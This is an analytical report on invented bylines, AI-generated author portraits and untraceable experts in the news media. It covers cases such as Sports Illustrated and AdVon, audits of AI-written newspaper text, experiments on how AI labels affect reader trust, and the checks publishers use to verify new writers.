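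Brown Brothers deleted huge numbers of articles and the profiles of Chen, Whitfield and many others once Futurism started asking questions. The company said this was part of a review it had begun in May. By 30 September it had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, according to Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*.

Ventures Media publishes Elle, Marie Claire and Forbes in Belgium. In June 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT found journalist profiles on the company's sites with AI-generated portraits, no contact details and no trace elsewhere online. One of them, "Claire De Wilde", was credited with just under half of the articles that Marie Claire's French-language Belgian site had published so far that year. Two others were credited with more than half of Elle Belgium's.

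After VRT contacted the publisher, the publisher renamed the profiles after the magazines and kept the articles. An executive said that it had all been a test by the technical team and that the articles were made entirely by AI, with no editorial review. According to a disclaimer now on the articles, the editorial team reviewed and edited the text after AI generated it. Both statements can be true only if the review took place later.

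The best-known case dates from November 2023, when Futurism reported that product reviews on Sports Illustrated's website carried the names of people who didn't exist. The portrait of one reviewer, supposedly a keen outdoorsman, was for sale on a website of AI-generated headshots. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, removed the reviews and ended its contract with the supplier, AdVon Commerce.

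AdVon assured The Arena Group that humans had written and edited every article. The Arena Group had meanwhile learned that AdVon had writers use pen names to protect their privacy. Two people involved told Futurism that AI had produced at least some of the text. Pixel Envy's *‘Sports Illustrated’ Says the Articles Published on Its Website Under Fake Names* quotes one of them calling it "absolutely AI-generated". In a later Futurism investigation, excerpted on downes.ca, AdVon did not dispute the false names or the AI portraits but maintained that humans had written the articles.

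Everyone therefore agreed that the names and faces were false, and disputed only who wrote the text. AdVon did have an AI writing tool, which apparently produced between 10,000 and 90,000 reviews for more than 150 publishers, according to the media newsletter Indicator. This makes the denial harder to believe about AdVon's business as a whole, but it doesn't settle who wrote the reviews at Sports Illustrated. The privacy explanation is also unconvincing, because a pen name would have protected a reviewer's privacy without a false photo or an invented biography about life outdoors.

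Indicator adds that several AdVon reviews at USA Today later carried new bylines matching the names of AdVon's chief executive's wife and mother. A reader who looked up those names could have found two real people without learning who wrote the reviews.

### Real names and labelled machines

Clickout Media, which buys publications and earns money from links to online casinos, has also used AI reporters with made-up faces. Some of their portrait files still had "ChatGPT" in the name. Ben Touati, a real writer, had a contract with the company from January 2024 and wrote for its technology site Techopedia. He told Waugh that AI-written articles kept appearing under his name at the German operation in the days after he left it. The articles are still online under someone else's byline. Clickout says it uses AI-assisted content "where appropriate", with human checks.

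Touati would pass most identity checks because he exists, answers reporters and worked for the publisher. Something similar happened in September 2026 to a Cleveland.com reporter, who found her byline on a story published during her honeymoon. The site said it had added her name by mistake, and it moved the story to a desk that uses AI tools.

Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site, avoids the problem by labelling its AI reporter, Decrypt Agent, as AI. Readers may not want financial news from software, but Decrypt doesn't give the reporter an invented career at Deloitte or NASA. The quality of the articles is a separate question from whether readers are deceived about who wrote them.

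### How the eight writers compare

| Case | Time from first known article to exposure | Firmest evidence | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaux Blanchard | About 4 months | Publishers' findings and an invented town | The writer, from fees |
| Business Insider's other essays | Up to 17 months | Contradictory lives and copied photographs | The writers, from fees |
| Mississippi Free Press | Less than a month | Invoice in another name, backed by a second editor | The writer, from a fee |
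| Victoria Goldiee | More than 3 years | Denials by people quoted | The writer, from fees |
| Brown Brothers Media | Unknown | The company's admission | The publisher, from web traffic |
| Ventures Media | Several months | The publisher's explanation | The publisher, from cheap articles |
| Sports Illustrated | Unknown | The supplier's use of false names | The publisher and its supplier |
| The eight writers | Up to 11 years | None yet for invention | Possibly the companies they praised |

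Like the confirmed inventions, the eight dealt with editors at a distance, left few traces outside their articles and accumulated bylines that made the next editor less likely to ask questions. The AI-generated portraits of Kuznetsov and Jackson resemble the one in Mississippi. An editor never managed to get Jackson onto video, and Goldiee similarly switched to a voice call at the last minute. But Goldiee is probably a real person, so avoiding video is weak evidence that a writer was invented.

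The differences between the cases are at least as large as the similarities. Blanchard is known to have published about seven articles in a few months, while the four writers from May produced more than 1,000 over a decade, many of them before a chatbot could have helped. An essay that takes five minutes to generate is profitable at $230. A human-written article about a crypto token in 2017 took work, and many contributor sections paid little or nothing. If the eight were invented, somebody else presumably had a reason to pay for the writing. That reason could have been promotion, but a real consultant looking for clients would have had the same reason.

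None of the confirmed cases combines invented writers with crypto promotion on other people's websites. Clickout's motive is the most similar, because it makes money from casino links, but it owns the sites and doesn't need to deceive their editors. AdVon was organised most similarly, as a single supplier whose made-up reviewers appeared at several publishers. Those publishers knew they were dealing with AdVon, whereas no publication has said it knowingly took the eight writers' articles from a supplier.

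Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* that Movchan Agency, a public relations firm, pitched stories to journalists through made-up publicists, some with AI-generated faces. This makes the suspicion about the eight profiles more plausible, but it isn't evidence against MarketAcross or InboundJunction, which deny that their staff run any of them.

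Promotion might also explain how invented writers could last for ten years. Blanchard and "Wales" both ran into trouble over payment, but a writer paid by the company being praised doesn't need to invoice the publication. Blanchard's other mistake was describing a place that doesn't exist. Gladius was a real company, and an editor who checked an article about it in 2017 would have found its founders. But a real freelancer writing about Gladius would have passed the same checks.

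### Why the known cases are a biased sample

All of these cases came to light because someone made a mistake or someone else got curious. An invented writer who sent a matching invoice and stuck to plausible subjects would not have been discovered. The known cases therefore probably make invented writers look clumsier and shorter-lived than they are.

Business Insider had been publishing the suspect essays since April 2024, but its purge did not come until two weeks after Press Gazette asked about Blanchard. Press Gazette asked because Furedi had looked up a town in Colorado. If he had ignored the pitch, as he normally does when ChatGPT has clearly written one, the other 38 essays might still be online.

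Editors who catch one fake tend to find more. The Grind, a Toronto magazine, delayed its June 2025 food issue after a writer admitted that the people and places in an article about local restaurants were "fictional composites". When the editors rechecked the other articles they had commissioned, they strongly suspected that AI had written seven of them. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, an editor at the British newspaper who had caught one AI-written pitch wondered how many others had got through. A desk head at a tabloid told the editor that such pitches arrive in "a blizzard".

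The bias also affects which kinds of invented writer become known. Suppose there are 200, half created to collect fees from publications and half to promote companies that secretly pay for it. If problems with invoices and made-up interviewees expose 40 of the fee-seekers, but mistakes expose only five of the promoters, then 40 of the 45 known cases (89%) would involve fees. Promoters would look rare even though they made up half the total.

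Lists like Tobitt's are also biased because they collect only scandals involving AI, so they would leave out a made-up columnist from 2017 with a stock photograph and a human ghostwriter. The lack of a confirmed case that closely resembles the eight is therefore only weak evidence that the eight are real. It isn't evidence that they are invented either, because that reasoning would justify suspecting any writer with a clean record.

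A careful promoter would probably be exposed in a different way from Blanchard. Futurism learned how AdVon operated by interviewing its current and former workers and obtaining internal documents. If a company ran any of the eight bylines, the people who wrote the articles or approved the bills would know, even if the editors knew little.

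## How common invented sources are and how readers respond

Coverage of cases like these often claims that invented journalists and sources are spreading and that they damage trust in news. GIJN made both claims in November 2026, when it likened the spread of AI-fabricated news to an epidemic that threatens society's trust in journalism. There is good evidence that AI-written text is spreading, weaker evidence for invented experts and almost none for invented writers. The evidence about trust comes mostly from experiments with AI labels, which don't show how readers react when they learn that an author never existed.

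An invented expert is quoted in an article, whereas an invented writer is named as its author. Either can be invented without AI, and real people also publish AI-written text. In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal defended a column by the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller that Pangram had judged to be entirely AI-written. According to Tobitt, Druckenmiller confirmed using AI but denied that it had written the whole column, adding, "My name is on the piece. It's my message." An audit of AI text would count this column even though its author's identity is not in doubt.

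One person can also fall into all three categories. Waugh and Ponsford (2026) reported in *Faces of fakery* that Global Work and Travel had admitted that its travel writer and media commentator, Jessie Chambers, was not real. Her blog posts were mostly AI-generated. The company described her as a "representative voice" for its staff.

### Counts of doubtful experts

*Named* (Waugh, 2026), the best-known count, lists more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared more than 1,000 times in British newspapers, magazines and websites. It includes only people who didn't seem to exist, not real people who exaggerated their expertise.

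Much of the total probably comes from one group of companies. A month earlier, *Dubious experts deployed by MyJobQuote published more than 600 times* (Waugh, 2025) had identified at least 15 doubtful experts who spoke for MyJobQuote, a website for hiring tradespeople. The content marketing agency NeoMam found experts by searching a database of press releases. Press Gazette then searched Google by hand and found more than 600 articles from the previous four years that quoted them, including 172 that quoted the same gardener. MyJobQuote did not respond to requests to verify the experts. By January, MyJobQuote and two related companies accounted for more than 20 of the names on the list. If the 1,000 appearances include the earlier 600, these companies produced more than half.

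Press Gazette also corrected the list by removing a relationships expert who spoke for a dating website. The photograph printed with her comments had also appeared under the names of two pornographic actresses, but the company said that it hadn't supplied the photograph and that she had 14 years of experience in the industry. A picture of somebody else was not enough to show that she was invented, so the borrowed-looking portraits of the eight writers may not be enough to show that they were.

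Waugh and Ponsford's February report gives a proportion, which a list of invented experts can't do because it leaves out the real ones. NeoMam collected the 50 most recent articles containing phrases such as "expert warns" from each of The Sun, the Daily Express, the Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star. Of the 250 articles, 24 (9.6%) relied on experts who did not exist, whom nobody could trace, or whom the article never named. The breakdown by newspaper adds up to 25 rather than 24, with nine in the Mirror, seven each in The Sun and the Mail, two in the Express and none in the Star.

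Press Gazette chose these newspapers because they had published doubtful experts before, and NeoMam chose the phrases because publicists often use them. Invented experts are especially likely to appear in articles selected this way, so the share across the whole press should be much lower than the nearly one in ten found here.

NeoMam's *The rise of untraceable experts in UK press* gives a much higher figure, 33%, for what seems to be the same research. NeoMam looked for each expert on the website of the company they represented, then on trade and review sites, and finally on social media. It counted experts as untraceable if it found nothing or if it found a real person with no sign of the claimed expertise, such as a marketer posing as a gardener. The untraceable share was 46% in home and gardening sections but 15% in finance, the subject closest to most of the eight writers' work. NeoMam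 competes for press coverage with the agencies it criticises, although it has published its method.

### Journalist-request services

Some doubtful experts reach newspapers through journalist-request services, where reporters post questions for experts and publicists to answer. Waugh (2025) recounts in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* how a publicist used two of these services, ResponseSource and Qwoted, to get publishers to quote "Barbara Santini", a psychologist who did not exist. The publicist worked for a sex toys website and retailers of the cannabis extract CBD. The usual aim is to get newspapers to link to a company's website, which improves its position in search results.

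Waugh (2026) reports in *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content* that Qwoted has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts. The platform handles at least 15 violations a day and blocks about 50 clients a day from signing up. At that rate it would refuse more than 18,000 sign-ups a year, though some may be repeat attempts by the same people under new names.

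The violations include AI-written answers from real people, so they aren't a count of invented people either. Shelby Bridges of Qwoted described business owners whose assistants run their accounts and answer reporters' questions with ChatGPT. Qwoted also banned a finance expert who had appeared in CBS News, the New York Post and Business Insider but had failed its verification process. He did not answer Press Gazette's requests to confirm that he exists.

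In September 2026 Qwoted removed a supposed art therapist from Cyprus whom the media had quoted more than 30 times in the preceding months. Waugh (2026) reports that her details were false, that her portrait and much of her output seemed to be AI-generated, and that Press Gazette could not verify her existence. The article's headline, *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, goes further than these findings.

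Jelena Skene, co-founder of another service, Pressflow, said that its worst surge came on 6 October, when a colleague posted a link to the service on X and 37 people signed up within a couple of hours. Pressflow rejected 25 of them (68%) because it doubted that they were genuine. That share is probably far above its normal rate.

People who run these services believe the problem is growing. Bridges dates the rapid increase at Qwoted to ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while Skene noticed much AI use at Pressflow only from the second quarter of 2025. They see the applications every day, so their accounts deserve some weight. But both services sell vetted access to journalists, and neither has published its rejections month by month. Repeating the 250-article search every year would be a better test than these accounts or Press Gazette's list, which could grow just from more searching.

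### AI text in newspapers

The largest audit of newspapers is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Researchers from three universities and Pangram, the company that makes the AI detector used in the study, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram's detector labelled 9.1% of the articles as AI-generated or as a mixture of human and AI writing. In a sample of 1,000 articles, the rival detector GPTZero matched 78.4% of Pangram's AI labels and 98.4% of its human labels.

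People probably see less AI text than the 9.1% suggests, since small newspapers used it most. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% at larger ones. It flagged 16.1% of science and technology articles.

The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Seven (3.5%) disclosed the use of AI. Twelve of the newspapers had public policies allowing AI use, two had public policies forbidding it, and 186 had no public policy on it. In the audit's conference version, the researchers describe checking 100 flagged articles, five of which disclosed AI use.

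The best evidence of growth comes from opinion pages, because the researchers applied the same detector, Pangram, to several years of them. Among 44,803 opinion articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Pangram flagged only five of the 5,029 articles published before December 2022, so false positives can't explain the rise. Most of the flagged authors were occasional guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists, while veteran columnists had almost no flagged work.

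*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) compared detectors on 1,000 American news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026. Pangram labelled 188 of them as AI, about twice the 9.1% share in the earlier audit. This result can't be used to update the earlier figure, because the articles were assembled to test detectors and may not have the same mix as the press as a whole. The newer set also has no separate category for mixed articles, which made up 43% of those flagged in 2025.

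A Turkish study, *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), found no clear growth in AI use in news articles. Its researchers trained a detector and ran it on 300 randomly chosen articles for each year from 2023 to 2026, from three outlets with different politics. They estimated that ChatGPT had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of them. The rate may have stayed steady because Turkish newspapers used little AI, but a detector that wrongly flagged one in 40 human-written articles would produce the same result.

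Other counts cover the web in general. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Chavda (2026) looked for significant signs of AI authorship in English-language webpages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) corrected its estimate for the detector's errors and the make-up of its sample. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a study by the search-marketing firm Graphite, which counted an article as AI-generated if AI had produced more than half of it. Pangram also examined company announcements on the distribution service PR Newswire, as Aerts (2026) reports in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*.

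| Study | Texts | Share containing AI text |
|---|---|---|
| *AI use in American newspapers* | 186,507 newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1% |
| *From Perceptions To Evidence* | 300 Turkish news articles a year, 2023 to 2026 | About 2.5% |
| Chavda | 10,000 webpages, July 2026 | 10% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Webpages open to automated collection, August 2026 | About 24% |
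| UTS, on Graphite's study | 65,000 articles published from 2020 to May 2025; repeated in early 2026 | 52%, then 50% |
| Aerts | PR Newswire releases, June 2026 | 48% |

The two webpage studies were a month apart, but one estimate is more than twice the other, presumably because they defined AI text, chose pages and handled errors differently. Graphite's estimate hardly changed between its two studies, and it had found that growth slowed after a peak in November 2024.

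The figure for press releases had roughly doubled in a year, which matters for newspapers because reporters take quotations from releases. In one Calexico Chronicle article in the American audit, Pangram classified a quotation as AI-generated and the rest as human-written. Somebody had probably supplied the quotation to the reporter.

### The missing count of invented writers

None of these studies counts invented writers, since text detectors don't check identities, and no such count may exist. The American audit came across one newspaper, Argonaut, whose articles were all AI-generated and whose reporters were AI personas. The researchers could find nothing about its staff online. But they weren't checking the identities of the 34,608 authors in their sample, so finding one such newspaper among 1,528 is weak evidence of how common invented writers are.

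Someone could estimate how common invented contributors are by picking contributors at random from several publishers and checking whether each matches a payment record or a person an editor has met. Business Insider's review of its own records came closest to this, but it covered only one publisher, and no rate was published.

Without such a count, the number of known cases depends on who is investigating. GIJN attributes more than 50 author personas to the Brown Brothers sites, about as many as the experts on Press Gazette's list. Harrison Dupré and Christian exposed these personas in September 2026, but the company had stopped using them in May. A tally of known invented writers would therefore have jumped while the actual number was falling.

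Even if all eight writers were invented, they aren't good evidence of recent growth either, because most of their bylines are older than ChatGPT.

### Experiments with AI labels

Surveys show that many people dislike the idea of AI-written news. According to figures cited in the American newspaper audit, 56% of Americans told Pew they would feel less confident about a news article if they knew AI had written it. In a survey by the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, only 19% were comfortable with AI-generated news, and 30% with news that people and AI had produced together. The questions were about hypothetical articles, and people may respond differently to real ones.

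Experiments that attach different labels to the same text are more informative. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. Participants seemed to assume that AI had produced the whole article without human supervision.

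In an experiment with 1,483 Americans, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon (2025) found that people trusted articles less when a label attributed them to AI, but did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. Listing the article's sources largely removed the effect. Readers may therefore care less about AI than about seeing where the information came from.

A smaller study, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring behaviour. Its 40 participants each read 12 short articles, in three sessions of four. The articles in each session were attributed to a single fictional news outlet. They had no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a paragraph describing AI's role, the human review and how to report errors. After each article, participants rated its fairness, bias and accuracy and could spend a token to see the original source. After each session,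 they decided whether to subscribe to the outlet.

The detailed disclosure lowered trust scores and subscriptions, while the one-line disclosure had no clear effect on either. Both made people check sources more often, especially the detailed one. Around two-thirds of people still preferred the detailed version.

The token is the better measure of behaviour because participants believed they had a limited supply. Source-checking doesn't only reflect distrust, since participants said in interviews that they checked mainly when a topic interested them. The decision to subscribe was a yes-or-no answer about an outlet that didn't exist, so it is closer to a stated intention. All participants read the articles without disclosures first, so tiredness or familiarity may have affected the later results. With only 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the one-line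 disclosure.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises further research on AI disclosure. Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed using AI, whether or not the disclosure was voluntary. Other studies found that AI labels made little difference to whether people said they would engage with social media posts. Labels may therefore lower the ratings people give in questionnaires while hardly changing what they click on or share.

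### Labels are not discoveries

Writers sometimes cite these experiments as evidence of the damage invented journalists do. After the "Margaux Blanchard" case, Tangermann wrote in *Wired and Business Insider Accidentally Published AI-Generated Slop Articles* that AI was eroding trust in what people read online, citing a University of Kansas study and research by the organisation Trusting News. Both looked at the effect of telling readers that AI had been involved. Wired's readers saw no such label, so they can't have lost trust for this reason until they found out.

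The discovery of an invented writer could do more damage than a label, because readers learn that somebody deceived them. It could also do less, if readers blame the deceiver rather than the publication, or never hear about it. The experiments above cannot show which is true. To find out, researchers could have people read an article and later tell some of them, chosen at random, that its author did not exist, and tell others only that it contained an ordinary mistake. The researchers would then measure whether people still believed the article and whether they returned to the site over the following weeks.

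Some loss of trust would also be reasonable, because readers who learn that a site never checked its contributors should rely on it less. GIJN raises the more worrying possibility that people will start to dismiss genuine investigations by careful publications too.

### Whether readers care about the byline

Most readers may never look at the byline. Prajod and colleagues cite research in which readers often ignored or misunderstood general AI labels and based their trust mainly on the outlet's reputation. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports a similar pattern for chatbots. A tipster led Press Gazette to the four writers in its May report, after their bylines had appeared on more than 1,000 articles.

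Even when readers notice who wrote a text, it may not affect how much the text persuades them. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, labelled as the work of an AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. The messages moved people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved. The writer's identity may matter more in financial journalism, because advice to buy a crypto token is harder to judge on its merits than a policy argument.

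Distrust of the news also has older causes. Gallup found that 72% of Americans trusted the mass media in 1976 and only 32% in 2016, years before chatbots could write articles. Lee (2026), in *Inside the media’s fake expert problem*, cites Press Gazette's list alongside an Ipsos finding that 46% of people worldwide have little or no trust in newspapers, magazines, television and radio. The finding may show why publishers should worry about their reputations, but it does not show that dubious gardening experts in British tabloids harmed those reputations.

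These are good reasons to doubt that invented writers have had a large effect on trust so far. But invented writers also can't answer for their mistakes, which is a problem whether or not readers notice anything. One of MyJobQuote's experts recommended essential oils for getting rid of rats. The British Pest Control Association had no record of him and said the oils don't work, so a household that followed his advice would have given the rats more time to breed. A reader who wanted to know where the advice came from would have had nobody to ask.

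Editors can question a real author about a suspect article. In early 2026 a reader told The New York Times that one of its book reviews resembled an earlier one in The Guardian. The newspaper asked the freelance reviewer, who admitted that an AI tool had put material from The Guardian into his draft. He said he hadn't used AI in his previous reviews for the newspaper, and the newspaper found no problems in them.

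A publisher is still responsible for an article whose writer was invented. Britain's main press regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, told Press Gazette that publishers must ensure the sources they quote are real. A publisher can correct or remove a false article without finding its author, but it may not be able to find out why the author praised a particular crypto token or whether anyone paid for it. People who bought Gladius tokens in 2017 after reading a favourable article might want to know both, even if they never noticed the byline.

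## What publishers and Google changed

Most publishers that discovered an invented or unverified writer removed that writer's articles. Several also promised stricter checks on new writers, but none has published results. Google has written new rules about false authors but has not shown that it can detect such authors.

### Three ways to deal with a published article

A publisher can delete an article without comment, replace the text with an editor's note at the same web address, or leave the text up with a warning.

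Silent deletion is the quickest way to stop an article from misleading people. It also avoids a public accusation, which could lead to a defamation claim if the writer turned out to be real. But readers who acted on the article never learn that it was in doubt, and an editor who follows a link to it finds only an error page, which a site redesign could also have caused. In January 2025, a Dutch book's author complained that the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar had misdescribed the plot. According to Tobitt, the magazine took the article down and republished a corrected version without answering the author's questions about AI. The publisher did not admit that AI had written the article until a news organisation asked.

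An editor's note in place of a removed article at least confirms that something was wrong, though many are as vague as Wired's note about the "Margaux Blanchard" article. The Guardian wrote only that it had removed Victoria Goldiee's essay "for editorial standards reasons". Dwell called its removal a retraction and apologised to the people the article had cited. The editor of the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland was more specific. He told readers that the quotations were probably fabricated and apologised directly to the people quoted, whose colleagues may have read them.

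Publishers have mostly put warnings on articles by real authors who broke rules on AI. In August 2026 the Financial Times added a note at the top of a Harvard professor's column saying he had used AI to condense a longer draft. Two Australian publications treated the same contributor differently. Crikey removed four of her articles after she said she had used ChatGPT for tasks including proofreading and alternative phrasings. The Saturday Paper left hers online with a note at the bottom about her limited use of it. Readers may miss the note there, but they can still read the article and judge it.

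These authors could explain what they had done. When a publisher can't reach the writer, it can only warn readers that it doesn't know who wrote the article or why. The text may also keep appearing in search results and chatbot answers without the warning. Scientific journals accept a similar risk when they keep retracted papers online, labelled as such, so that other researchers can see what the papers claimed.

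After a site deletes an article, a web archive may hold the only public copy. The Daily Beast credited the Wayback Machine for its copy of a photograph that a Business Insider essayist had submitted as his own. But the archive may never have saved a page, or may have saved it without its pictures, and site owners can ask it to exclude their pages. For the eight writers, the lost material could include publication dates, disclosures of payment and the old articles that would make a good control for an AI detector.

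Whether a publisher should leave an article up depends on what harm it can still do. An article about Gladius is unlikely to sell the token now that the company has closed, so leaving it up with a warning would mislead few people and preserve evidence. If an article recommends a token still on sale, it is better to replace the article with a specific note and keep the text, the emails and any payment records. In both cases, the publisher should say that it could not confirm the writer's identity, without calling the writer fake, so that the statement remains accurate if the writer comes forward.

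Reporting about false authors can also become harder to find. *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026) describes a claim filed under American law against Press Gazette's coverage of Clickout Media. That law protects search engines from liability if they promptly remove links that someone alleges infringe copyright, so a link can disappear before anyone has judged the claim. The article can stay online, but an editor searching for a company or a byline may not find it.

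### Checks on a new writer

| Check | Known case | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the payment name to the byline | Exposed Blanchard at Wired and "Joseph Wales" in Mississippi | Almost none if the site pays writers | The writer is unpaid, or the site pays informally |
| Ask past editors | Confirmed the deception in Mississippi | A few emails | The past editors never checked either |
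| Contact quoted sources | Exposed Goldiee's interviews | An hour or more per article | The article quotes nobody, or a publicist supplied real people |
| Hold a video call | Reuben Jackson never joined one | About 15 minutes | The caller gives a false name |
| See an identity document | Might have exposed the use of an academic's name at Business Insider | Loss of privacy, and data to protect | A real person lends their name, or the document is forged |
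| Run an AI detector | Missed the Blanchard article at Wired | Seconds | It can miss AI text and can't identify anyone |

Asking for **payment details** has the best record for the effort it takes. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that Blanchard could not provide enough information for Wired's payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. At both Wired and the Mississippi Free Press, the check worked only after publication, because that was when the writer asked for money. Setting up payment before publication would take no more work.

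However, Index on Censorship and Naked Politics both paid Blanchard, so how well the check works depends on how strict the payment system is. Honest freelances also ask for PayPal, especially if an international bank transfer would use up much of a small fee. The check also does not cover unpaid contributors, who may include many of the eight.

**Past editors** can help a publication avoid repeating another's mistake by confirming whether they have met or paid the writer. Having published the writer's work proves little. At a webinar reported in *How Reach and Immediate are rising to the AI disinformation challenge*, Press Gazette's editor-in-chief, Dominic Ponsford, warned that some fake experts had appeared in perhaps 50 different places.

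Another editor, who commented on Press Gazette's first Blanchard story, had asked Blanchard for samples of earlier work and received two scholarly papers with the name "Margaux Blanchard" pasted over the real authors' names on the first page. The editor noticed a different surname at the top of later pages and found the real authors with a web search. He said he might have been fooled if he had already seen Blanchard's name in well-known publications.

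**Contacting quoted sources** tests the article as well as the writer. Even asking the writer for the sources' contact details can help. When The Grind challenged its suspect writers, some supplied false phone numbers and addresses for their supposed interviewees. Another editor tested Blanchard by accident. While rejecting a pitch, the editor made up an example of the sort of person a good article might feature, and Blanchard promised to interview that person.

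Sophia Epstein, a former editor at the technology publication Digital Frontier, started asking writers for identification from their interviewees. This is a stronger check, but it means private people have to give identity documents to a freelancer who may be a fraud. It would be safer for the editor to call the interviewee's employer on a publicly listed number. Talking to the interviewee alone may not be enough to confirm who they are. In June 2025, Waugh reported that The Telegraph had withdrawn an interview with a banker supposedly struggling to pay school fees, because the man had deceived its reporter about his identity.

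This check would have done little about Business Insider's personal essays, which were about the writers' own lives. A reverse image search would have worked better. *The fake writers behind those pulled Business Insider essays* (Roush, 2025) reports that The Daily Beast used such searches to confirm that some contributors' photographs came from elsewhere online. The eight writers' articles might well pass a source check, since a publicist can supply a real executive who will confirm every quotation.

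### Whether a video call still helps

A video call can deter someone using several bylines at once, but it doesn't confirm the caller's name. If nobody knows what "Joe Liebkind" looks like, anybody could turn on a camera and claim to be him. A caller needs software to fake their appearance only if they have to resemble a known person or a portrait already online.

In 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a researcher with no experience of image manipulation had taken 70 minutes, on an old computer, to make a real-time fake suitable for a job interview. Fake video had already been used for fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred HK$200 million (about £20 million) after a video meeting with fake versions of senior colleagues. The Hong Kong police thought that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, which would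 not work in an ordinary interview.

In *Holding the Line*, a Princeton report based on a workshop with journalists and technologists, Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ask how a reporter can now be confident of who is on a Zoom or phone call. They point out that the websites and organisational records reporters usually check are also becoming easy to fabricate. This makes older records more valuable, because someone inventing a writer today can't easily add that name to a university's 2005 graduation list.

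A call is still worth making because the editor can question the writer. Goldiee's answers exposed her even though she had switched to voice only. An editor could ask how the writer found each source and what they had to leave out of the article. A chatbot could suggest answers during the call, but it would have to invent details that the editor could then check.

### Identity documents and AI detectors

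An identity document can show that a real person has a particular name, and commercial services will compare a passport photograph with a live picture of its holder. This check might have caught the person who apparently used an academic's name at Business Insider, but it would not catch a real freelancer who submits an agency's articles under their own name or lies about their experience. The publisher also has to protect any copies it keeps, since criminals could use leaked documents to impersonate its writers.

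AI detectors performed badly in the best-known case. After Blanchard's odd request for payment, a Wired editor ran the story through two detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a human. Wired concluded that the story was an AI fabrication only after checking the details more closely and exchanging more messages with the writer. Wired didn't name the detectors, and a better one might have flagged the story. The published version had also been edited, which may have hidden some traces of AI.

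No single check would have caught everyone, but editors don't need to run every check on every pitch. Suppose a magazine receives 300 pitches a month and accepts ten from writers it doesn't know. Spending 45 minutes checking each pitch would take 225 hours, more than a full-time job, while checking only the ten accepted writers would take seven and a half hours. Even this would be difficult for an open platform such as Hacker Noon, which publishes many outsiders, but it could show readers which writers' identities it has confirmed.

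### What publishers changed

Wired said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat of the Blanchard case, and that editors should always be confident that writers are who they claim to be. Following its existing fact-checking rules would probably have prevented the case.

Business Insider has said less publicly. The staff memo reproduced by Roush mentions "bolstered" verification protocols but gives no details, so other publishers may know that its old procedure failed without knowing what replaced it. Some secrecy is understandable, since publishing the checks would help impostors pass them.

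The newspaper publisher Reach, which had quoted several of the doubtful experts, has been more open. It tightened its vetting of public relations agencies and began giving its journalists a research tool that flags suspicious emails, checks the sender and looks for evidence of the person elsewhere. The tool ignores "circular" references, which would include a biography copied from site to site. Gary Rogers of Reach described its output as red flags for a journalist to check, not a verdict. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect tool, provided journalists do the checks even when they are on a deadline.

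Smaller publications have mostly described plans. The Grind said it had strengthened its vetting of new writers and would check facts earlier and use AI detectors. The Mississippi Free Press was writing an AI policy and arranging staff training. Waugh (2026) reports in *PR bodies launch campaign against fake experts after Press Gazette investigation* that two British public relations trade bodies also asked journalists to check both sources and the publicists who offer them.

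It is unclear whether any of these changes work. Tobitt's list of AI scandals, last updated in September 2026, includes no later case of an invented contributor at Wired or Business Insider. That is mildly encouraging, but Business Insider also had no known cases for more than a year while it was publishing the suspect essays. A publisher could run a better test by letting an outside researcher, with a senior executive's agreement, submit pitches from invented writers and count how many got through. Publishing the number of real newcomers wrongly turned away would be just as useful.

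### Writers with good reasons to hide

Strict checks can exclude honest writers. A newcomer has no past editors to call, and a writer abroad may lack a suitable bank account or a connection good enough for video. The Grind's editors learned to look for American spelling and awkward follow-up emails, and Kevin Edwards of the Mississippi Free Press noticed that his fake authors seemed to come from outside the United States. These clues helped in both cases, but they also fit many real people who write in a second language.

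Established writers have an advantage over newcomers because editors already know them. When The Wall Street Journal defended Stanley Druckenmiller's AI-assisted column, its opinion editor cited the newspaper's long relationship with him. Such relationships are good evidence of identity, but editors who rely on them alone will keep publishing the same people.

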